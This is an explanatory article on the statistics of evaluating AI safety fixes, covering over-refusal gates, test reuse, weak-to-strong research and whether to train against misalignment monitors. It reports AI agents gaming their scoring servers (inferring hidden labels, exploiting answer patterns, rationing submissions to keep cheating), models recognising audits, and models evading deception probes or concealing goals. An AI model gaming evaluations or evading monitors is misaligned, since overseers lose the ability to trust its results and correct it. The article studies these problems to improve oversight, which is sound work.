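| Rejections that involved over-refusal | 69 | 84 |
| Winner's search score | 21.61 | 38.66 |
| Highest rejected score | 48.02 | 54.42 |
| Untrained model's over-refusal | 1.011 | 1.002 |
| Gate line | 1.024 | 1.005 |
| Winner's over-refusal (95% interval) | 1.047 (1.024 to 1.071) | 1.015 (1.004 to 1.030) |

The over-refusal check decided both searches, because every submission that outscored the 32B winner failed it, as did all 12 that outscored the 72B winner. The winners themselves barely passed. The lower end of the 32B winner's interval equals the threshold to three decimal places, and the 72B winner cleared its threshold by 0.001. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the 72B winner's pass/fail result is subject to real measurement noise.

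An average of 1.015 over 548 conversations means that the judge gave about 8 points in total above the minimum. One more point in a single conversation would raise the average by 0.0018, which is more than the 0.001 margin and could be enough to turn the pass into a rejection.

Passing this gate is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is statistically significant. The 32B winner's over-refusal exceeds the untrained model's by 0.036, and the interval widths imply a standard error of roughly 0.014 for that difference. The increase is therefore about 2.6 standard errors, which would be significant in an ordinary test of the difference. For the 72B winner, the difference is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold. These figures are rough because they rest on the assumptions that the two audits are independent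 and the ratings are roughly normal. Candidates whose over-refusal happened to measure low were also more likely to pass the gate, so the true differences are probably larger.

The increases in over-refusal are tiny in absolute terms, and the gate stopped the obvious cheats. The 32B submission that scored 48.02 had an average over-refusal rating of 1.871, far outside any plausible error. But the judge rated over-refusal in the same conversations that Petri used to draw out harmful behaviour, and an auditor trying to provoke harm presumably makes few harmless requests. The increase might be larger among ordinary users, and a separate set of harmless prompts would show whether it is.

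Both searches stopped improving before they ended. The 72B winner appeared with 80 hours left, and none of the next 112 submissions beat it. The agents may have run out of ideas, or the winner may have passed the gate by luck, in which case a challenger would need similar luck or a better fix to beat it.

### A weaker guard against trade-offs

The joint searches also used a different formula for the search score. With ten behaviours, several of which the untrained model already handled fairly well, the plain geometric mean would often have been zero. Chen and colleagues instead took the geometric mean over only the behaviours that improved, then multiplied it by the share of the ten that improved:

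score = (number improved / 10) × geometric mean of the improved shares.

This formula sometimes gives a higher score for making a behaviour slightly worse than for making it slightly better. The 32B winner closed 9.4% of the headroom on harmful uplift (practical help with doing harm) and scored 21.6. If it had closed only 5%, with everything else unchanged, it would have scored 20.3. If it had made harmful uplift slightly worse, that behaviour would have dropped out of the geometric mean and the score would have been 21.4.

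The searches therefore relied on another gate to prevent such trade-offs, which rejected any submission that made a behaviour significantly worse. Harmful uplift got worse in 135 of the 340 submissions for the 32B model, more than any other behaviour, but this gate rejected only two submissions. Most of those declines were small enough to be noise, though some were presumably real. The winner improved all ten behaviours, as did nine of the ten best submissions that passed, so there is little sign that the flaw in the formula determined the winner.

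### Capability losses that the main gate missed

The ten main searches had a gate for general ability, which also rejected a method only when two 95% intervals did not overlap. It tested general knowledge (300 questions), school mathematics (200) and following checkable instructions (200). With 200 items, one standard error is about 3 points, so the intervals separate only when the scores differ by about 12 points, or 3.9 standard errors. Chen and colleagues similarly say that a method passes unless the drop exceeds roughly 11 to 13 points.

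The winning methods' scores fell by amounts just inside that limit. Instruction-following fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of the ten failures (prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violation and hallucination), and the reward-hacking winner lost 10 points in mathematics. An ordinary test of the difference would detect drops of about 8 to 10 points on benchmarks of this size, so it would probably have caught most of these. Selecting winners from the methods that passed the check would produce this kind of clustering just below the limit, but training a small model for safety in 30 minutes may simply lower scores by about that much.

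Chen and colleagues say that passing the gate rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged. A narrower limit would need more test items, and a developer would have to decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable.

### When the audit becomes the target

Another search is more relevant to real products because it trained an early checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) of Claude Opus 4.8, a model Anthropic has released. The checkpoint had been through some initial training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment work. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores slightly lower than Opus 4.8 on a general capability index, tried to improve it. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried over 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap on Petri using about 2,400 examples. The released Opus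 4.8, after its full training, closed 72%.

In its public summary, Anthropic says that these scores nearly match and that the winning solution is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production procedure. Both claims depend on the 65% and 72% scores being comparable.

The ten main searches used Petri as the confirmation test, but this search used it to score candidates. Neither the paper nor the summary reports a test of the winner that the search had not already used, and neither reports one for the two searches on open models.

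The 65% is the best of more than 50 noisy scores, so we should expect it to be somewhat too high. A larger worry is that the winner may be fitted to this particular audit, as the prompt-injection winner was to its one benchmark. Petri covers ten behaviours and its auditor can vary the conversation, so the fit is unlikely to be nearly as narrow, but every score still came from the same auditor and judging rules. The released model's 72% came from much broader training, and nothing in the paper suggests that Anthropic chose that model for its score on this audit. The gap between the two models could well be wider than 7 points on a new test.

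Chen and colleagues warn that their data efficiency result does not directly apply to overall alignment, because they measured only the ten failures they set out to fix. Production training also has to address many other behaviours, which presumably use some of its data.

In a chart caption, the paper calls the scores from the two searches on open models "final re-audited values". A second audit removes the winner's curse only if the team had already chosen the winner from the first audit, and the caption leaves this unclear. Either way, a second Petri audit with the same auditor and judge would not show whether a fix suits Petri in particular. The paper mentions no re-audit for the Opus 4.8 run.

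Models may also behave well because they notice the test. Anthropic acknowledged when it released the third version of Petri that a model can often tell from artificial details that it is being tested. Chen and colleagues also had a gate for this, but it depended on a judge looking for signs of suspicion in the conversation, so a model that recognised the audit without showing it would pass.

A better check would have taken fairly little extra work. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios to the tool's library, and the researchers could have kept a similar batch out of the search. They could then have run the frozen winner and the released model on that batch with a different auditor and judge. This comparison would have avoided the winner's curse and been less exposed to the quirks of one audit.

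### How A3 kept a test apart

An earlier project from the same fellowship programme did set some data aside. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe an agent that starts from one example of unsafe behaviour and tries to fix the whole class of failures behind it. The agent proposes hypotheses about which kinds of request trigger the behaviour, and generates 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests for each. It then divides the hypotheses into three sets:

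- About 70% supply training data.
- About 20% supply validation data, which the agent uses to choose among 30 rounds of training settings.
- About 10% form a separate test set, made up of hypotheses that differ markedly from the training ones.

Splitting the data by hypothesis gives a stricter test than splitting individual requests at random. A random split can put reworded versions of one trick in both the training and test data, so a model can pass by learning that trick. A3 splits by hypothesis, so its test set contains kinds of request that the model never trained on.

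The goal was a failure rate below 5%. On sycophancy, the fine-tuned model narrowly missed it, failing on 5.3% of the separate test set. But that set was small. Ten rounds of five or six hypotheses, with 20 harmful requests each, produce 1,000 to 1,200 requests, and the test set would be a tenth of those, or about 110. Six failures in 113 would give 5.3%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 11%, so the result doesn't show whether the fix met its goal.

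The test set also came from the same generator as the training data, and the same judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored it. Unfamiliar requests weren't always harder. A simpler method that Zhang and colleagues tried on jailbreaks failed on 19% of the validation set but 12.7% of the separate test set.

The strongest evidence for A3 comes from benchmarks that it did not create. On an established sycophancy benchmark, the model's failure rate fell from 68.0% to 42.0%, with margins of error of about 2.5 points. On a political neutrality benchmark, its score rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. These are large improvements on independent tests. They also show how little the 5.3% tells us about sycophancy in general, since the same approach left a failure rate of 42% elsewhere. (The two tests define and provoke sycophancy differently, so the gap between 5.3% and 42% doesn't measure overfitting alone.)

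To limit side effects, A3 also required that no capability benchmark fall by more than 1%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the sycophancy fix lowered accuracy from 52.9% to 52.4%, but each figure had a margin of error of 2.5 points, which is too wide to reliably distinguish a loss of half a point from a loss of two.

Zhang and colleagues also found that training settings tuned for one model could fail badly on another. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B with baseline settings they had tuned by hand for Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama's MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided that drop by making 85% of the Llama training mix ordinary data, but then it reduced sycophantic failures by only a little over 2 points.

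## A weak-to-strong training method that did not carry over to a production model

In April 2026, four months before the search over 1,601 methods, the same fellowship programme at Anthropic published an automated search in which nine AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The best method scored almost perfectly on the data that guided the search. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's production models, they found no improvement they could distinguish from noise.

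### Learning from a weaker teacher

Developers train AI assistants partly on human judgements about which answers are good. This works only while people can tell. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what will happen when a model knows more than its supervisors, for instance when it writes a million lines of complicated code. They had no superhuman model to test, so they let a small model play the part of the human:

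1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. This is the weak teacher, and some of its labels are wrong.
2. Train a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, the best the student could have been expected to do.

The student could learn to copy the teacher's mistakes. But a large model has already learned a lot from its original training, so the teacher's labels may only need to show it which task to do.

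To score a training method, we need to know how far the student got from the teacher's level towards the ceiling. Suppose the teacher is right on 60% of test questions, the student on 72% and the ceiling model on 80%. The student has gained 12 of the 20 points available. This share is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher) = (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6.

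A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it matches the ceiling. PGR is like headroom closed, except that the top of the scale is another model's measured score instead of a perfect score.

A narrow gap between the teacher and the ceiling magnifies noise here too. With 1,000 test questions, the student's score of 72% has a standard error of 1.4 points, which is 0.07 of a 20-point gap but would be 0.28 of a 5-point gap.

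Results varied a lot between tasks. Burns and colleagues added a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. On language tasks, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. On predicting which of two chat replies people prefer, ordinary training usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

### Nine agents and 800 hours

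In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave their agents this last kind of task. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or about 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. The agents cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees.

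Each agent started from a different vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal workings) or reweighting the training data. The agents shared findings and code. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that a second team of nine, given no suggestions, reached almost three times the human score. The 0.97 is therefore the better result of two searches.

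The comparison with the human researchers is uneven in other ways too. The agents had the humans' code to build on, and two people have at most 336 hours between them in a week, including sleep. But the agents' lead is so large that these advantages matter less than what the 0.97 measures.

### The data behind the 0.97

The researchers removed all the correct labels from the agents' workspaces. To score a method, an agent sent the student's predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. The test questions came partly from the same sources as the training data and partly from two other benchmarks. They were held out in the sense that nobody trained directly on their labels.

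However, the agents could submit as often as they liked and used the scores to decide what to try next. Both parts of the chat test therefore served as validation data. As Wen and colleagues write, "essentially our test set is a validation set". They kept two other tasks out of the main search, one judging whether mathematical answers are correct and the other doing the same for code.

The number of candidates the agents scored was not reported. A training run took less than two hours, so 800 agent-hours were enough for at least 400 runs, although some methods needed many runs. One that scored 0.93 combined 16 separately trained copies of the student. An agent could also change a few predictions and resubmit them without training anything.

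Not knowing the number of candidates makes little difference to estimates of how much ordinary luck inflated the best score. If the standard error of one score is 0.07, as in the example above, the best of 100 equally good candidates will score about 0.18 too high on average, and the best of 1,000 about 0.23. Both figures are much smaller than the agents' 0.74 lead over the humans. But this calculation assumes that the candidates were fixed in advance, and these agents were adapting to the scores.

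Another problem is that weak-to-strong research is meant for situations where nobody has correct labels, yet every PGR is calculated from them. Even a small use of those labels can raise PGR. Burns and colleagues tracked the student's accuracy on the correct test labels during training and kept the version with the highest accuracy. This raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on chat preferences and 15 on language tasks, compared with training to the end.

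They called it cheating to use the correct labels to decide when to stop training, but most of the gain was probably real. Late in training, the student starts to copy its teacher's mistakes, and stopping earlier avoids this. Someone without correct labels wouldn't know when to stop, so they couldn't get this gain. The same may be true of some of the agents' gains from hundreds of hours of scores.

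Burns and colleagues scored their methods against correct labels many times during development, but held out their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks. Wen and colleagues held out two tasks but used the same pair of Qwen models to test them.

### How the agents exploited the scoring

The agents also raised their scores in ways that had little to do with learning from a weak teacher. In the mathematics and coding data, they found patterns that revealed the right answers. They ran code they were supposed to judge without running it. Some trained the same method with many random seeds (the starting numbers for the random choices in training), kept the model that scored best, and used it to train the next one. Others worked out some of the hidden labels from the server's replies.

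None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and kept using exploits.

Right after describing the shortcuts in mathematics and coding, Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified "these entries", but it doesn't say whether it also threw out results that benefited from lucky seeds. Wen and colleagues describe the exploits but don't describe a systematic check of every attempt, such as the one Chen and colleagues later ran on their 1,601 methods. An informal check could easily miss a lucky seed, which leaves some doubt about the 0.97.

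Because of these shortcuts, the researchers ran their main search on chat preferences, where they had found fewer ways to cheat. A separate test set does not expose a shortcut that also works on its questions. The mathematics data had a second test set drawn from a different competition, and the coding data had one with harder problems, but methods that exploited patterns in the data scored well on these too.

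### From chat to mathematics and code

The researchers tested whether the agents' ideas worked elsewhere by applying two that the agents had found on chat preferences to the mathematics and coding tasks. They could retune the settings for each task but not add or remove parts of the method. They then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4.

| Method | Test | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top method | Chat preferences | Nothing, since this test guided the search | PGR 0.97 |
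| Top method | Mathematics | Task | PGR 0.94 |
| Second method | Mathematics | Task | PGR 0.75 |
| Top method | Code | Task | PGR 0.47 |
| Second method | Code | Task | Made matters worse |
| "EM Posterior" | Chat helpfulness, on Claude Sonnet 4 | Data, model and training system | +0.5 points, within noise |

The mathematics result is the strongest evidence that the top method has a real effect. The search used only chat data, so a method that had scored well there by luck should have done no better than usual on mathematics. The top method scored 0.47 on code, which is half its mathematics score but still double the human baseline. If the researchers retuned the settings by looking at test scores, both scores will be somewhat too high, though probably not by enough to change this conclusion.

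The second method may have failed on code because it relies heavily on the judgements the strong model makes before any training on the task, which were much poorer on code than on mathematics.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues identify the method tried on Sonnet 4 as EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences, well below the top score of 0.97. They report no production trial of the method that scored 0.94 on mathematics. The table therefore does not show one method falling from 0.97 to nothing as it was applied further from its original setting. Anthropic gives that impression by saying that it tried the agents' "most effective method" on Sonnet 4, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats the claim.

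EM Posterior tries to correct the teacher's labels before the student learns from them:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which of two replies is better, using several wordings and both orders, and record how strongly it leans each way.
2. Estimate how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example.
3. Combine the two into a corrected probability for each label.
4. Train the student on the corrected labels, use its answers to improve the estimates, and go round again.

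Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the teacher prefers reply A and, on examples like this one, picks the better reply 70% of the time. The strong model leans the other way and gives A only a 20% chance of being better. The odds in favour of A are then

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.2 / 0.8) = 0.58,

which is a probability of 37%. The method has overruled the teacher. But if the strong model has almost no preference and gives A a 50% chance, the odds are 0.7 / 0.3 and the probability is 70%, exactly what the teacher alone would imply. When the strong model's preferences are weak, the method has nothing to correct the labels with, and it turns into ordinary training on the teacher's labels.

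Wen and colleagues say the method did not carry over because the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels in Anthropic's production data. The 0.5-point gain came from the best of the configurations they tried, so selection inflates it slightly.

### What could have made the gain disappear

Luck in the original search can explain only part of the failure to carry over. EM Posterior's score of 0.78 was probably too high, since the researchers singled it out as one of the top performers. But if the standard error was about 0.07, a method with no effect would have had to score 11 standard errors above its true value to reach 0.78. The researchers do not report rescoring the unchanged method on fresh chat preferences with the same two Qwen models. That would have shown how much luck and the agents' adapting to the original test had together inflated the score.

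The method may instead have depended on features of the Qwen models or the public chat data. This explanation fits both the diagnosis of weak preferences and the second method's failure on code, which also came from relying on the strong model's untrained judgement. Wen and colleagues lean towards this view, and say that the agents tend to exploit structures specific to the dataset and models they work with.

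Production training also differs from small experiments, and a method that works in them may need settings in production that the researchers didn't find. The method may have failed for this reason, or because it depends on the Qwen models or the chat data. The available results can't distinguish these explanations, because the trial changed the model, the data and the training system at once.

Finally, the trial may have been too small to detect a modest gain. Suppose it used 2,000 comparisons, and the models trained with and without the method differed in correctness on a tenth of them. The standard error of the difference would be 0.7 points, so a result of +0.5 would be compatible with anything from a loss of 0.9 to a gain of 1.9. Wen and colleagues don't give the number of comparisons or the size of the noise. They also don't give the teacher's score or the ceiling, so the 0.5 points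 can't be converted into a PGR. It would be a quarter of the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling if that gap were 2 points, but a fortieth if it were 20.

The researchers do not treat the result as final, because they tested only one idea and measured the model's preferences crudely. They made it answer A or B in a single token (the unit of text a model produces at each step), without letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities it assigned to each full reply. They suspect that the model had the preferences and that they failed to elicit them.

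That is plausible, but it depends on why the preferences looked weak. If Sonnet 4's base model could tell the replies apart but its one-token answer didn't show it, a better way of asking would make the method work. If the production data mostly pairs replies of nearly equal quality, there may be little preference to find however the researchers ask. Either way, the method as the agents left it did not work in the setting where Anthropic would want to use it, and its score of 0.78 had not indicated that it would fail there.

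Anthropic recommended letting agents test their ideas on several domains and datasets during the search. Chen and colleagues did so in August, and their fixes kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. But these larger models were small open models that the researchers trained with their own set-up.

The production trial would have been more informative if it had included a run of Sonnet 4 trained on correct labels, using the same system and test. If correct labels had raised the score by 10 points and EM Posterior had raised it by 0.5, the method would clearly have failed in production. If correct labels had also made no visible difference, the trial could not have detected a good method.

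## Drawing new candidates until one passes a misalignment test

The agents in Anthropic's searches saw how each attempt scored and used the scores to decide what to try next. A team could instead train a model without looking at the test, run the test only once at the end, and, if the model fails, throw it away and start again with a different idea. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued that rejecting models in this way is very different from training a model to pass.

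His argument is about tests that a model either passes or fails. For such tests, the winner's curse matters less than how likely a model that passes is to be safe.

### MacDermott's example

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 survey of the debate, describes his example. ("CoT" is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) A team has a list of training ideas, only 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as its developers intend. The team also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

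Suppose the team draws ideas at random and trains 1,000 models. About 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those pass too. So half the models that pass are aligned, compared with a tenth of all 1,000.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models) = (10/90) × (90/10) = 1.

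Odds of 1 correspond to a probability of 50%. The second fraction, which equals 9 here, is the likelihood ratio. It measures how strongly a pass supports alignment.

Suppose the team instead penalises the model during training whenever it fails the test. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to get round, so a small adjustment would let any misaligned model that fails pass while staying misaligned. Training will tend to make that adjustment because doing so removes the penalty. All 1,000 models then pass, 900 of them are misaligned, and the probability that a passing model is aligned is back to 10%.

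Rejection can't do this kind of damage because it only keeps or discards models the list already produces. In the example, 18% of models pass, so rejection can make any type of model at most 5.6 times (1/0.18) as common. If one model in 10,000 has a quirk that makes the test miss its misalignment, at most about one in 1,800 of the passing models will have it. Training against the test has no such limit, since it can build the quirk into every model.

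MacDermott also gives a bleaker case. If only 1% of ideas work, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the odds that a passing model is aligned are (1/99) × 2, or a probability of about 2%. He accepts that testing would then do little good. Even his main example falls far short of a model anyone should release. To go from a 10% base rate to 99% confidence, the team would need a likelihood ratio of 891.

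### Why more draws don't weaken a pass

If a team tests 150 useless fixes and each has a 1% chance of passing, at least one will probably pass. But if the team knows the rates and the draws are independent, a model that passed on the fortieth attempt deserves no more suspicion than one that passed on the first.

Let p be the share of ideas that work, a the pass rate of aligned models and b the pass rate of misaligned ones. Any one draw fails with probability f = 1 − pa − (1−p)b. The chance that the first k − 1 draws fail and the next is an aligned model that passes is f^(k−1) × pa. For a misaligned model that passes, it is f^(k−1) × (1−p)b. The failures contribute the same factor to both, so it cancels:

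P(aligned | first pass on draw k) = pa / (pa + (1−p)b).

The answer doesn't contain k. In MacDermott's example it is 50% on the first draw and 50% on the fortieth.

The 150 useless fixes don't contradict this. None of them works, so any pass is false, whether it comes on the first draw or the last. The evidence is that this particular model passed a test that few misaligned models pass. The fact that the search ended in a pass adds no evidence, because a search that goes on long enough will end in one whatever is on the list.

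If the team instead trains N models and keeps the one with the highest score, the winner's curse applies. The pass rates of 90% and 10% already account for lucky passes, but the winning score is not adjusted for being the highest of N.

Keeping the top scorer also favours any model that exploits a flaw in the test. Suppose 1% of misaligned models do this and get near-perfect scores. They account for 9 of the 180 passes in the example, so a team that stops at the first pass ends up with one of these models 5% of the time. If the team instead trains 100 models and keeps the best, the chance that at least one of them exploits the flaw is 1 − 0.991^100, or 60%, and that model will probably have the top score. A team that wants to rely on MacDermott's argument therefore has to set the pass mark in advance and keep the first model that passes.

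### What a run of failures reveals

In practice, a team doesn't know what fraction of its ideas work. Those ideas also tend to share assumptions, so nearly all of them may be bad, and a run of failures is evidence that they are.

Suppose the team thinks it equally likely that 10% of its ideas work or that only 1% do. With the same test as before, 18% of draws pass if 10% of the ideas work, and 10.8% pass if 1% do. In the second case, a model that passes has only an 8% chance of being aligned. Each failure multiplies the odds that only 1% of the ideas work by 0.892/0.82, and the eventual pass moves those odds part of the way back.

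| Failures before the first pass | Chance that 10% of ideas work | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 34% |
| 5 | 52% | 30% |
| 20 | 24% | 18% |
| 50 | 2% | 9% |

So the number of draws matters only because the failures are evidence about the list and the test. They might mean that the test rejects more aligned models than the team thought, which would lower the likelihood ratio and therefore the final probability. If a team reports its passing model without the failures, readers can't tell whether the probability that the model is aligned is 34% or 9%.

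### When earlier results shape the next candidate

The analysis so far assumes that test results don't influence what the team draws next. MacDermott admits that machine learning doesn't really work like this, since developers use the scores of earlier ideas to choose later ones. But he thinks ordinary validation is still much closer to random draws than to training against a test, and that it overfits far less in practice.

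That may be right for a researcher who tries a dozen ideas. It is less plausible for adaptive searches like those of Chen and colleagues, because the candidates in such searches are not independent draws from a list.

Suppose such a search gradually finds what gets a model past the test, raising the pass rate of misaligned candidates from 10% to 60% while everything else stays the same. Of 1,000 candidates, 90 aligned and 540 misaligned ones now pass, so the chance that a passing model is aligned is 90/630, or 14%. The test has lost most of its value even though nobody trained a model on it.

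A good search should also find better ideas, which raises the share of candidates that are aligned. This can make up for a weaker test, but only if the increase is large. If 60% of misaligned candidates pass, the aligned share would have to rise from 10% to 40% to get back to MacDermott's 50%.

The team can't tell from its own records which of these has happened. In the bad case, the overall pass rate rises from 18% to 63%, and a passing model has a 14% chance of being aligned. If the search had instead left the test as good as ever and raised the share of aligned candidates to 66%, the overall pass rate would also be 63%, but a passing model would have a 95% chance of being aligned. There are mathematical limits on how much a search can exploit a test that it reuses, but the team needs a confirmation test to find out what this search did.

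### A second test helps only if it fails differently

If draws are again independent, the team could give every passing model a second test with the same pass rates as the first. If the two tests' errors are independent, 81 of the 90 aligned models pass again but only 9 of the 90 misaligned ones do, so the probability of alignment rises from 50% to 90%. If the second test makes exactly the same errors as the first, all 180 models pass again and the probability stays at 50%.

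Most pairs of tests will be somewhere in between. If the tests' errors have correlation ρ among misaligned models, a misaligned model that passed the first test passes the second with probability 0.1 + 0.9ρ. For aligned models with the same correlation, the probability is 0.9 + 0.1ρ.

| Correlation of errors | Misaligned models that pass again | Aligned models that pass again | Chance of alignment after two passes |
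|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 92% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 95% | 63% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 more than doubles the share of misaligned models that slip through, from 10% of the remaining ones to 28%.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about layers of protection. Developers often hope that several imperfect safety techniques will be reliable together because one will catch what another misses. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which they might fail, and point out that combining techniques that fail under exactly the same conditions would add no protection.

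When AI agents do the research, their errors are likely to be correlated. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* lists shared weights, training data and methods among the reasons, and warns that an overall safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every piece of evidence in it is correct. For example, two audits that use the same judge model will tend to miss the same subtle lies.

A team can estimate the correlation if it has models it knows are misaligned. Suppose it has 200 of them, and 20 get past each test. If the errors are independent, about 2 will get past both. If 11 do, the correlation is about 0.5. The team needs many misaligned models because the estimate depends on the few that pass.

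### Which tests to train on

Training against a test looks pointless in MacDermott's example partly because he assumes that training changes only whether misaligned models pass and never makes an aligned model more likely. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training can do both. Its author thinks that current models are fairly well aligned partly because developers already train them on ratings of whether an answer looks good.

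The survey quotes a more general version of this reply from Neel Nanda, who researches the internal workings of models. He says that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour (a measurable stand-in for what developers want). He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on a model's outputs but forbid training on its internals, and thinks experiments should settle the question. In the experiments the survey covers, some models learned to evade a detector and others became more honest, depending on how strong the detector was and how the researchers trained the models.

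If every model passes a test after being trained on it, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1, so by Bayes' rule it gives the team no evidence that a model is aligned. Training on the test then matches MacDermott's 50% only if it has raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 50%. Some training might do that, and teaching a model to be honest across thousands of varied situations seems far more promising than penalising it whenever one particular lie detector goes off.

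Bronson Schoen, whose comment the survey also quotes, gives the best answer to Nanda. He says the important thing is to have a detector that was not used in training. Without one, a team that stops seeing bad behaviour can't tell whether the behaviour has gone or has only become harder to see. In the example, the team can't tell whether the base rate rose to 50% or stayed at 10%.

Nanda replies that there are many possible detectors, and that breaking one need not break the rest. One of his examples is a probe, a small classifier that detects properties such as deception from a model's internal activity. A team that trains a model against a fixed probe can probably train a new probe afterwards and use it for the evaluation. He is more worried about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so during training, because the model may end up with nothing that any probe can read.

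The survey proposes training on some proxies and saving the others for evaluation. That seems sensible and is compatible with MacDermott's argument, since the reserved tests still work as he describes. But the survey also points out that a test can be only partly kept out of training. A new probe of the same kind as one used in training may have much the same blind spots. If so, a model that learned to evade the old probe will often evade the new one, and the evaluation will be much less reliable than its error rate suggests.

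### Whether iterating is any different from training

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* suggests that one use for a misalignment detector is iterating against it to study ways of preventing or removing misalignment, and that this would be more useful the more robust the detector is. A reader asked whether iterating really differs from optimising, since optimising against a detector seems likely to produce misalignment that the detector no longer picks up.

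Drawing new candidates differs from training against the test in how much each result shapes the next candidate. If a model fails and the team moves on to an unrelated idea, the result has hardly any influence on the next candidate. If the team keeps small variants of whatever passed, over hundreds of rounds, it is optimizing against the test as training would, only more slowly. A more useful middle course is to investigate why the model failed and fix the cause. For example, if a model lies because its training data rewarded confident answers to unanswerable questions, the team can correct the data. The test result still shapes the next candidate, but the team has a reason to expect the fix to remove the fault itself as well as the signal that revealed it.

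Such explanations can be wrong, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that this is a particular problem for alignment. In most fields, later experiments or real use eventually expose a mistake. But if a model is dangerous enough, developers who release it because of a mistaken safety assessment might discover the error too late to correct it.

This objection is much stronger for some failures than for others. If a fix for sycophancy in a small model only hides the problem from one benchmark, researchers can discover this at little risk by holding new conversations with the model. Iteration can work in that case if they do so. But if a capable model conceals its goals until it has a real opportunity to act on them, researchers may have no safe way to create the situation that would reveal the fault.

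### The test's error rates are estimates too

All these calculations assume that 10% of misaligned models pass the test. Someone has to measure the actual rate without releasing dangerous models to see how many cause disasters.

The usual substitute is to train some models to misbehave in known ways, run the test on them, and measure the share it catches, which is the test's sensitivity. A small trial gives only a rough estimate. If the test catches 18 out of 20 planted faults, the 95% interval for the share it misses runs from about 1% to 32%. If those two figures replace the 10% miss rate in MacDermott's example, the chance that a passing model is aligned could be anywhere from 24% to 89%. If the test catches 180 out of 200, that range narrows to between 40% and 62%.

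Planted faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones, particularly if the people who planted them also designed the test. If the test's sensitivity was measured on models from outside the search, it doesn't apply to candidates that the search has adapted to the test. Even if the test catches 90% of misaligned models at the start, a misaligned model produced after a hundred rounds might well pass.

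A team could measure this directly by running its search on models with planted faults. The agents would look for changes that get these models past the test, in the same way and for as many rounds as in the real search. The team would then use each fault's known trigger to check whether the misbehaviour is still there. If 60% of the models that are still faulty now pass, the test is much weaker against this search than it was against random draws.

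## What repeated use of the same test set does to scores

An agent can fit its candidates to a hidden test without seeing the questions, because each score depends on the right answers. If it changes its answer to a single yes/no question and the score goes up, it learns the right answer to that question. Most scores reveal much less, but a search can collect hundreds of them. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), ARC Prize, a contest built on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks by 2024, and its organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

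### How random guesses can earn a high score

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on a hidden test that requires no skill at the task. Applied to 200 yes/no questions, it goes like this:

1. Submit 150 lists of random answers.
2. Keep every list that scores above 50%.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the lists kept, and submit the result.

About 70 of the random lists will score above 50%, and those will average about 53%. So on any one question, each of these lists has a 53% chance of being right. A majority of 70 such votes is right about 69% of the time. (If m lists are each right with probability 1/2 + ε, the majority is right with a probability of about Φ(2ε√m).)

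| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority of the lists above 50% | Either one on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 55% | 50% |
| 50 | 58% | 61% | 50% |
| 150 | 59% | 69% | 50% |
| 600 | 61% | 84% | 50% |

With 150 lists, the ordinary winner's curse adds 9 points to the score and the vote adds 19. The gap widens with more lists because the winner's curse grows slowly, while the vote's advantage at first grows with the square root of the number of lists. Only the last submission used earlier scores, so a single round of adapting is enough to produce the larger gain.

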